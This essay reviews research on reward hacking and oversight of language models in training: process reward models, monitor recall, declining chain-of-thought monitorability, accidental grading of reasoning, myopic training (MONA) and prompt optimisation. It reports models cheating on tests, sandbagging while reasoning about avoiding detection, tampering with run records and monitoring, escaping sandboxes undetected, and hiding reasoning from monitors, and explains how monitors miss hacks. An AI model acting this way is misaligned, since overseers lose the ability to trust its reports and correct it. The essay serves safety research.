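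With the ordinary process reward model (PRM), the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the policy filled its solutions with repetition. Conditional Reward Modeling avoided this without using any correct answers during the policy's training. But its PRM was trained on the Math-Shepherd data, so the step rewards already contained the outcome information.

The answer check raised the minimum rule's score by 4.5 points but the new method's by only about one point. On the 2024 AIME, adding the check lowered the score from 43.3% to 33.3%. That is a difference of three problems out of 30, which could easily be chance.

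### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Process rewards can also repair a fault in the outcome reward. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied solutions that reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning. A "Miracle Step" is a jump to the right result without a derivation. In one example, a model trained on final answers had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two failed guesses, it stated the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for $n=1$, and declared it the only solution.

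The researchers think memorised answers are a likely cause of Miracle Steps. When they made the model reply without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers, the correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning.

They then trained with a model that scored the whole solution against a rubric written for each problem. Miracle Steps fell by 71%. The share of 2024 AIME problems that the trained model could solve with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The gap between the rate of right answers and the rate of right answers with valid reasoning shrank from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points, which means many solutions were still unsound.

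This is good evidence that supervising the reasoning can correct an outcome reward that reinforces the wrong thing. It worked because the scorer could detect the fault. The researchers had first catalogued the ways solutions go wrong and designed the rubrics to penalise them. The rubrics also covered the whole solution, so the scorer could detect when a conclusion didn't follow from the earlier steps. A scorer given only single steps might have missed this.

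### When the outcome check has the flaw

Most of these studies measure success by comparing answers with known correct ones. With this check, an exploit of the step scorer shows up as rising step reward and falling accuracy, and gating the step reward or fading out its weight can remove most of the incentive for the exploit. Both remedies work by making the outcome check decisive, which is the wrong choice if the undesired strategy passes that check and the step scorer doesn't penalise it.

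Suppose again that the coding agent earns an outcome reward of 1 only if its program passes all the tests the agent wrote. Honest work passes 60% of the time, and easy tests always pass. Both get an average step score of 1, and $\lambda = 1$.

| Rule | Honest tests | Easy tests | Lead of the easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step score plus outcome | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Step score only if the program passes | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
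| Step weight faded to zero | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Using the minimum step score in the first row would change nothing, because no step has a low score. The gate doubles the reward advantage of writing easy tests, because honest work loses its step reward whenever the program fails. The reversed gate in *VeriGate* doesn't help either. If seven honest attempts fail and one attempt with easy tests passes, the results are mixed, so the PRM's scores aren't used and training reinforces writing easy tests.

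Of the experiments in these studies, the negative-answer experiment comes closest to testing a flawed outcome check, because Li and colleagues modelled the reward for negative answers on a grader that wrongly accepts them. When this reward had the same weight as correctness, nearly all the model's answers became negative. The gate prevented this because it depended on the correctness check. To decide which reward should control the gate, the researchers trained briefly on each one alone and picked the one that changed the model least. This method selected correctness in every setting they tried, but they warn that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the real goal. The method also can't help a developer whose only outcome check is flawed, because there is no better check to select.

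*Stop Summation* also reports that the answer verifier wrongly accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions, and training on them collapsed within five gradient steps. Anyone reading those solutions would have noticed the repetition. If the verifier had instead wrongly accepted solutions that read like ordinary work, the same run would have shown rising accuracy.

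## What monitoring of frontier training runs has shown

Laboratories training their most capable models often can't compare each attempt with a known correct answer, so they rely on monitors to flag suspicious attempts. Baker and colleagues gave the earliest detailed public account of such monitoring in March 2025. They described what it had caught during the training of a frontier OpenAI model, alongside the experiments in which they penalised suspicious reasoning.

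Two hacks had spread through nearly all of the coding environments. In one, the agent ended the program before all the tests had run, and in the other, it raised an exception that made the testing framework skip them. A monitor that read only the agent's actions caught 60% of these hacks, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

To calculate recall, researchers have to know which attempts were hacks. Both hacks left recognisable code, so Baker and colleagues could find them by searching for simple text patterns. But researchers can't write such a pattern for a hack they don't know about.

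### What a recall figure leaves out

Suppose a training run contains $K$ hacks of known kinds and $U$ of unknown kinds, and the monitor catches a share $\rho_K$ of the first and $\rho_U$ of the second. Its recall over all hacks is

$$\frac{\rho_K K + \rho_U U}{K+U},$$

but researchers can measure only $\rho_K$. In this invented example, there are 1,000 known hacks, and the monitor catches 95% of them and 10% of the unknown ones.

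| Unknown hacks | Measured recall | Recall over all hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 52.5% |
| 9,000 | 95% | 18.5% |

There is little reason to expect $\rho_U$ to be as high as $\rho_K$, because known hacks are the ones somebody noticed. For a hack the monitor cannot detect, $\rho_U$ is zero by definition.

Comparing the hacks that two monitors flag gives an estimate of how many both missed, but the estimate is likely to be too low. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one monitor flags 100 hacks, another flags 80, and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The monitors have found 140 of these, so both missed about 60. This assumes that the monitors miss hacks independently and that every hack can be caught. But two language models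 are likely to miss some of the same kinds of hack, and the estimate leaves out any hack that neither can recognise.

The scorer used in training may have these blind spots too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluator reduces many features of an answer to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same reward. A monitor that groups answers the same way can't tell them apart either.

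Researchers can know how many cases a monitor should catch if they plant the misbehaviour themselves. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR had agents try to complete a side task without the monitor noticing. Giving the monitor access to the agent's reasoning raised the catch rate for GPT-5 by more than 50 percentage points, but had a much smaller effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could be because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, or because monitors already caught Claude very often without it. These tests measure how well models hide a task the experimenters set, which may differ from how well a hack learned in training stays hidden.

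A search for a known kind of problem can still miss cases. In 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts with such signs and found no further incidents of similar severity. The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it still depended on recognisable signs and on Claude's judgement.

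One of these incidents also shows that reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor worse. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read the reasoning and found that they would have missed this incident, because the model's argument persuaded them too. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught such behaviour.

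The incident happened in a test, so it isn't evidence of what training rewards. But a monitor that accepts a false justification would presumably also accept it if a developer used the monitor to score steps. The model would then have fooled the step scorer despite writing out its reasoning in plain English.

### Newer models reveal less

Frontier models have become harder to monitor since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

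According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Baker and colleagues had expected such progress to make complicated hacks easier to hide.

Recent models are also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models omit content without being told to.

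In another test, the institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. Excluding refusals, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without an alarm in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 0.36 × 0.45 = 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

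Developers also report that their recent models are harder to monitor. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less "incriminating information" about its misbehaviour. Another passage, quoted by The Stack, describes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. When told about a monitor or instructed to evade it, Astra can also control its reasoning to make detection less likely.

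The reasoning can still be useful. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal workloads, but 凤凰网 reports that their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. METR found no evidence that any agent had altered its recorded reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

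Models may also behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. A monitor's recall on a test that the model recognises may therefore not apply to a training run.

### Why the decline is hard to attribute to rewards

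OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found causes of this decline other than reward for acceptable-looking reasoning, which experiments have shown can teach models to hide their intent. Some of the causes it found act before reinforcement learning begins. The study examined two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

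The first ability, working without written reasoning, improves as pretraining lowers the model's *perplexity*, meaning that the model predicts text better. Some changes to the model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase the second ability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to be better at working without written reasoning.

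OpenAI's earlier results were more reassuring. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models' control over their reasoning fell quickly with more post-training. The newer finding that reinforcement learning can increase this control may reflect newer models or different training tasks. Either way, the effect of reinforcement learning seems to vary.

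A falling score can also be a statistical mistake. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, re-examined a frontier training run in which monitors had seemed to become worse at detecting *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. The test sampled 30 answers to each problem with an instruction or hint that might cause sandbagging, and 30 without. It estimated the effect as

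$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_0,$$

where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the shares of answers showing the behaviour with and without the intervention. The researchers originally kept every problem with a positive difference.

Suppose a model gets 12 of 30 answers wrong with the hint and 10 of 30 without it. This positive difference could easily be chance. If it is, the model sandbagged no answers, and the test counts a miss against the monitor when there was nothing to detect. When an intervention has no effect, about half of the noisy estimates of its effect are still above zero.

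Late in the run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so problems like this dominated the score. Guan and colleagues now use some of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to calculate the score. With this correction, the apparent decline turned out to be noise, and fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about training step 600 onwards, too few to report a result.

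### When the reward function could see the reasoning

Some developers have put pressure on models' reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews several cases at Anthropic. A technical error let the reward function see the model's chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.

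Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%.$$

The figure for the smaller error is less than 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic check of whether changing only the reasoning in an episode changes the reward.

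Accidental exposure doesn't prove that the reward function penalised honest reasoning, or that the model learned to hide anything. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think these accidents are the main cause. He thinks a likelier cause is that the models don't strongly separate reasoning from output, which would allow the spillover that Drori and colleagues found in small models.

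Outsiders have examined OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning in more detail. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI that the damage was probably small. Letting the graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and found no difference in monitorability, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

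The review describes how these checks could miss damage that involves very few trajectories. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader penalised it for doing so. That would affect only about 15 trajectories per million, far too few to change the average scores, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer puts the probability that training suppressed such evidence at perhaps 3%.

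Whether so little pressure matters depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guesses that the run may have included ten trillion tokens. If the grader handled 1.5% of them and seeing the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, that would affect 1.5 billion tokens. Most of OpenAI's experiments on this question put more samples under pressure than the training of any of the released models did, and the reasoning didn't change substantially. But these experiments tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and rare admissions of bad intent might disappear at a different rate.

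### Hacks found in 2026, and what caused them

Laboratories continue to find reward hacking. Guan and colleagues state that OpenAI detects it in frontier models with monitors that read the chain of thought, and that the company aims to follow its own advice against putting strong pressure on the reasoning. Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, it also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning work.

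*Reward Hacking*, a summary of findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that cheating on tasks increased more between the base model and the fully trained one than any other category of misaligned behaviour Anthropic examined. Anthropic traced at least some of these effects to specific training data that had reinforced related behaviour. In one possible case of sandbagging, the model had a nearly perfect submission that was obviously the result of cheating, but it chose a less suspicious one and explicitly reasoned about avoiding detection.

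Researchers could recognise this choice because the model wrote down its reason. Without that explanation, the submission might have looked like an ordinary, slightly weaker result. Monitoring can therefore establish that hacks occur and that developers catch some of them, but it can't measure how often hacks go undetected.

These cases also can't show whether step rewards contributed. Redwood describes the affected OpenAI graders as scoring whole trajectories, not single steps. *DeepSeekMath* and some other publications from open-model developers describe methods that use step rewards, but they don't reveal which rewards led to the hacks at OpenAI and Anthropic.

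Even if the exact reward were known, a drop in the monitor's alarms wouldn't show that step rewards had reduced hacking. Suppose a laboratory adds step rewards halfway through a run and alarms then fall by half. The policy may be hacking less, or it may have moved to hacks that the monitor doesn't recognise. Honest skill and the range of strategies the policy tries also change during training. To isolate the cause, the laboratory would need a controlled comparison like the one Farquhar and colleagues made, with a ground truth that neither run had trained on.

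## Experiments that stop outcome reward from shaping earlier steps

Under MONA, an agent learns to prepare for later steps only from the overseer's forecast of what will help. Farquhar and colleagues call this forecast *non-myopic approval*, and MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms it.

The forecast can come from a hand-written rule, a model trained on human preferences, or a language model that checks steps against written principles. It can also come from a long research project, because training can use approvals that people worked out in advance. The agent may explain its step before the overseer scores it, although this gives it more opportunity to make a bad step sound good. The main restriction is that the forecast must not depend on what happened after the step.

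This excludes rollout labels like Math-Shepherd's, which would carry outcome information back to every step even if each step were trained only on its own score.

### Six ways to form the approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six constructions, roughly in order of decreasing safety. The right-hand column summarises what could still go wrong with each.

| Where the approval comes from | What can still earn it |
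|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | A step that misleads the overseer about their own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | A step that looks useful and isn't |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | A hack that the predictor notices and the overseer doesn't |
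| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and scores the result | A hack that the overseer completes without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer works backwards from the final reward | Every hack that ordinary training rewards |

Safety falls because approval increasingly depends on results. An overseer who has to predict a step's value gives no extra approval to a strategy whose benefit they can't foresee. Once results count too, a strategy can gain approval because it worked, even if nobody understands why.

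The safest way to construct approval is also the most restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues from there. They say their main experiments used this kind of approval.

With the prediction market, outcomes can easily influence the overseer's approval again. Suppose traders forecast the reward the loan agent will get after writing a given summary. Some may notice that the summary hints at the applicant's nationality, and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing about the hint. A market on whether the overseer would endorse the summary after a full explanation might avoid this, but someone would have to find the hint to settle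 the bets.

### Approval from a frozen model's decisions

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested one way of basing approval on outcomes. A frozen language model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent still trained on one step at a time, and it couldn't coordinate across steps.

The agent quickly learned to reward hack anyway. Swapping the applicant's nationality changed the decisions, because the agent conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, which swayed the frozen model.

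Two summaries from an agent with ordinary training show such a signal. Both describe a teacher who earns $61,468 a year and spends $61,113. The agent wrote that the Welsh applicant had a very low debt-to-income ratio, but that the English applicant's margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. Either remark could pass as an ordinary comment on the figures.

The mathematics explains why myopic training didn't help. Let $\mu$ be the frozen policy and $V^\mu(s')$ its expected future reward from the next state $s'$. If that value is the approval, the agent chooses the action with the highest

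$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^\mu(s')\right] = Q^\mu(s,a).$$

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that does this perfectly gets at least as high a return as $\mu$ itself. They present this as an advantage over imitation, which can at best match the policy it copies. But the return is calculated from the observed reward, including its flaws. They also prove that if $\mu$ is the best policy for the observed reward, MONA finds a best policy for it too, which will be a hack if the observed reward favours one.

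The coding agent's easy tests also score higher than honest ones in rollouts, so even a perfectly myopic agent would write them if it were trained on approval based on those scores. Myopic training therefore protects against a flawed outcome measure only if the approval doesn't have the same flaw.

### Noisy approval and longer horizons

In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues precisely controlled the quality of the approval by adding random noise to the perfect forecast. They again varied the optimisation horizon, which is the number of moves over which reward is optimised. A horizon of one move is MONA, and one as long as the episode is ordinary training.

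With noisier approval, the fully myopic agent pushed a single box into the hole less consistently, and agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even when the noise was large, there was still some horizon at which the agent performed well without hacking. One noisy setting had a standard deviation of 0.9, close to the reward of 1 for a box, so approval can be very inaccurate and still be useful.

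Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval.

The noise in this test was a mild kind of error because it was random and favoured blocking the camera no more than anything else. The errors of a human or a PRM follow patterns, which training can exploit.

The researchers could also identify a safe horizon because they knew the hack and how many steps it took. A developer who doesn't know the hack can't count its steps, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a conservative guess.

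A horizon of several steps also protects less fully than it seems to, because rewards beyond the horizon can still affect earlier steps indirectly. Suppose each step trains on its own reward and the next one. Step 1 then gets credit for the reward at step 2. That reward depends on what the agent does at step 2, which the reward at step 3 has influenced. Farquhar and colleagues think a horizon of several steps is probably less dangerous than ordinary training, but they find its effects hard to predict.

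### A small test of learned approval

A real overseer has no formula for the perfect forecast, so in March 2026 Heath replaced the one in Camera Dropbox with learned forecasts. Two simple classifiers used the time, state and move to estimate the probability that an episode would end in the intended behaviour and the probability that it would end in the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

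None of the agents trained on learned approval returned to frequent hacking, but most failed at the task. The best one never hacked and showed the intended behaviour in 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% for the original agent with perfect approval.

The two figures come from very different amounts of training. Heath's best agent trained for 1,536 steps and the longest runs lasted 3,072, while the original runs took about a million. If a training step is one move in the grid, 1,536 steps amount to only about 31 episodes of maximum length. Most configurations were also run only once, so chance could account for much of the result.

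Heath acknowledges that the lack of hacking may only show that the agents had learned very little. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole is unlikely to block the camera and deliver two. On a measure that penalises the second box, the best agent's average return was −0.363, compared with −0.5 for wandering for all 50 moves without delivering anything.

Ordinary training with the same budget would be the most useful comparison. If it also produced no hacks in 1,536 steps, the absence of hacks under learned approval would not be evidence that the approval prevented them. Longer runs might recover the missing performance or bring the hacking back.

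The design also leaves out the case MONA is meant for, in which the overseer can't recognise the hack. One of the classifiers learned to predict the hack, so somebody had to be able to recognise it in the training data. This is still a reasonable first test of an imperfect overseer.

### What the agent can no longer learn

Myopic training rules out strategies whose purpose the overseer can't see, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn this way. They consider the loss worthwhile when the outcome measure is flawed and a strategy the overseer doesn't understand could do serious harm.

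The essay on process-based supervision that imagined a model thinking for five hours predicts a far greater loss of capability, and suggests that a system trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. The main reason is that the overseer lacks the agent's context. An agent halfway through a long project may know that a particular file is worth reading because of something it noticed the day before. To reward that choice, the overseer has to distinguish it from hundreds of similar proposals that would achieve nothing, and learning the project well enough to do so means redoing much of the agent's work.

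Steps that gather information are especially hard for the overseer to judge. The agent should ask a question when it doesn't know the answer, but the overseer can't see what it knows. Training therefore rewards questions that would look useful to somebody in the agent's position.

These are good reasons to expect some loss, but I think approval can be less precise than they imply. The overseer can read the project's history and ask the agent to explain itself. Many mistakes are also easy to undo. If the overseer wrongly approves opening a page, both can see the result, and the overseer can then approve going back. The noise tests also suggest that approval can be imprecise, although they used a small grid, which is much simpler than an engineering project.

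All three environments in the MONA experiments had a planted flaw, so the agent that ignored later reward did better on the real goal. The experiments therefore don't measure how much performance an agent might lose by ignoring later reward. To measure that loss, researchers would need to compare agents trained with and without later reward on long tasks where the outcome measure is sound.

### Whether foresight brings manipulation back

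Farquhar and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued against myopic training in 2020. Part of Ngo's case is a mathematical equivalence. Take any approval function $M(s,a)$ and define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a').$$

An ordinary agent that maximises the sum of these rewards learns the same preferences between actions as a myopic agent that maximises $M$. Suppose the overseer's approval is 0.9 for honest tests and 0.5 for easy ones, and only one step follows, where the highest available approval is 0.7 in both cases. With $\gamma = 1$, the reward for the first step is 0.2 for honest tests and −0.2 for easy ones. Adding the last step's reward of 0.7 gives totals of 0.9 and 0.5, the original approvals.

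On this view, myopic training is not inherently safer, and a developer who can give good approval could give good rewards instead. Defenders reply that people make different mistakes when approving actions than when designing rewards. In the Boat Race gridworld, a reward for crossing arrows led agents to step back and forth over one arrow. Someone asked to approve each move would be very unlikely to have approved the backward ones. But the same person could have fixed the reward after watching the agent, so the reply is weaker when the overseer is paying close attention.

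Ngo's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that an overseer guiding a capable agent has to predict the consequences of each step in detail. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge whether the opening paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it accurately enough, the propaganda may influence them to rate the opening more highly.

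The frozen-model experiment gives this argument some support. Approval there was based on an actual continuation, and this caused the hack to return. A very accurate forecast could have the same effect. But a human forecast is much less detailed than a rollout, and an overseer who can't foresee the propaganda can't give credit for it. The protection depends partly on the limits of the overseer's foresight, which also reduce what the agent can learn.

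Myopic training also doesn't make an agent think only about the present, and Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it does. An agent that earns approval for steps with good expected consequences benefits from planning, and it may keep planning when nobody is approving its steps.

### How large a step should be

MONA still allows single-step hacks, such as the program that recognises each test. Farquhar and colleagues make what they describe as a pragmatic argument that these hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent.

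They say a step must be short enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is often a natural unit. A weak agent can safely take long steps, but for a strongly superhuman one the safe length is uncertain and may be very short.

Short steps can be harder for the overseer to judge. An overseer who scores the tests and the program as one step can compare them and may see that the tests are too easy, but the reward for passing then also trains how the tests are written. Scoring them as separate steps prevents this, but the overseer must then judge the tests before any program exists. With very short steps, the overseer would have to forecast the value of every small action, and many small actions have no obvious value on their own.

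### Paying for protection against hacks nobody sees

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for most systems. But they said a developer might need it for a very important safety property, if even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the monitor couldn't be trusted to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones.

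Some safety researchers doubt the cost would be justified even for the systems that will soon automate much of safety research, because they expect invisible long-term hacks to be rare there. They would rather spend the money on using weaker models where possible, or on limiting what a misbehaving model can do. Without evidence of harmful invisible hacks, a laboratory also has little reason to accept worse measured results.

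A hack that reviewers can't detect can still have effects they notice. Suppose a coding agent learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. Reviewers miss this, and when the software later fails, everyone blames the difficulty of anticipating every problem. A second agent, trained myopically, keeps the checks. The laboratory could find that the second agent's code causes fewer failures without ever identifying the hack.

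That comparison requires training the second agent, which costs money before there is any evidence of a benefit. Laboratories also need practice at giving useful approval, so one that first tries myopic training after a serious problem appears will probably do it badly. This is a good reason to research the method on realistic tasks now, but a weaker reason to use it in production.

The hacks that laboratories reported in 2026 don't settle the dispute, because somebody caught all of them.

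### Two recommendations and a way to combine them

Farquhar and colleagues want to limit the outcome reward's influence on earlier steps. They advise against ordinary full-episode training for any system whose reward includes a monitor, unless the developer can tolerate encoded reasoning. After experiments in which they penalised reasoning, Baker and colleagues instead recommended keeping the outcome reward and neither rewarding nor penalising the reasoning.

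| | Farquhar and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Trains only the step that earns it | Trains the whole attempt |
| Scores for earlier work | The overseer approves each step | Nobody scores the reasoning |
| Intended benefit | No incentive to set up a later hack | Reasoning that reveals a hack |
| Remaining problem | Hacks within a step, and lost performance | The hack still pays, so a monitor has to catch it |

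The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because an overseer can approve an agent's actions without scoring the private reasoning behind them.

One proposal combines step-level approval with monitoring of the model's private reasoning. At each step, the model first reasons about what to do in private text that nobody scores. It then presents a step, such as an action with an explanation, and the overseer approves or rejects it. Training rewards each step only for its own approval, so setting up a later hack earns no extra reward. A monitor checks the private reasoning for signs that the model is trying to deceive the overseer within the step, and developers keep the monitor's output out of the reward.

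The approval could still affect the private reasoning through the spillover that Drori and colleagues found, though their remedies might reduce it. The monitor would also become less useful as models learn to do more without writing anything down. The MONA experiments don't test the combination. In the loan task, for example, the agent had no private scratchpad, and the monitor had access to everything it wrote.

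### Putting the learned strategy into a prompt

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) instead let the outcome reward shape the model's whole strategy, but store that strategy in text. Biddulph also worked on MONA.

Ordinary training changes a model's weights, which people can't read. Biddulph and Carroll left the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B fixed and changed only its system prompt, the instructions it receives with every task. A stronger model looked at a batch of answers and their rewards, then proposed a new prompt. If the new prompt raised the average reward on the same batch, it joined a pool of candidates for further revision.

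They tried this on three tasks with flawed rewards:

| Task | Hack that raises the reward |
|---|---|
| Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which carry a hint towards a wrong answer | Give the hinted answer |
| Reply to users who ask whether a delusional idea is true | Agree with users who trust AI, and correct the sceptical ones |
| Connect two words through a chain of common phrases, then criticise the result | Leave out the criticism, so that the grader overlooks the faults |

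For comparison, they also trained the model's weights on the same rewards. Among models that hacked often, the prompts described the hack more consistently than the trained models' chains of thought did. The prompts tended to explain it in detail, while the chains of thought usually mentioned it only in passing, if at all. A reviewer can also read a single prompt that applies to every input, whereas each chain of thought covers only one answer.

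If a strategy is readable, it can also be edited. When Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the instructions that described the hack, hacking fell and performance on the intended goal rose. The flawed reward also fell, as it should when there is less hacking. They had told the second model which hack to look for, so this part of the experiment applies only when somebody has already found the problem.

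The setup of the comparison favours prompts. The researchers deliberately chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and these are the hacks a chain of thought is least likely to reveal. For hacks that require careful planning, they expect prompts to be about as revealing as chains of thought, but not necessarily more. Most of the runs also told the prompt-writing model to look for hacks, although a check without that instruction gave a result in the same direction.

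Training the weights took roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as optimising prompts. But in two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as the trained weights. A developer who wants the best score would still have to train the weights, but could optimise prompts first to look for flaws in the reward.

In rare cases, a prompt produced hacking indirectly, without describing it. A prompt also doesn't have to mention anything the model already does. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model hardly ever criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimised prompts didn't have to discourage self-criticism. A coding model that already tended to write easy tests could likewise keep doing so under a prompt that never mentions them.
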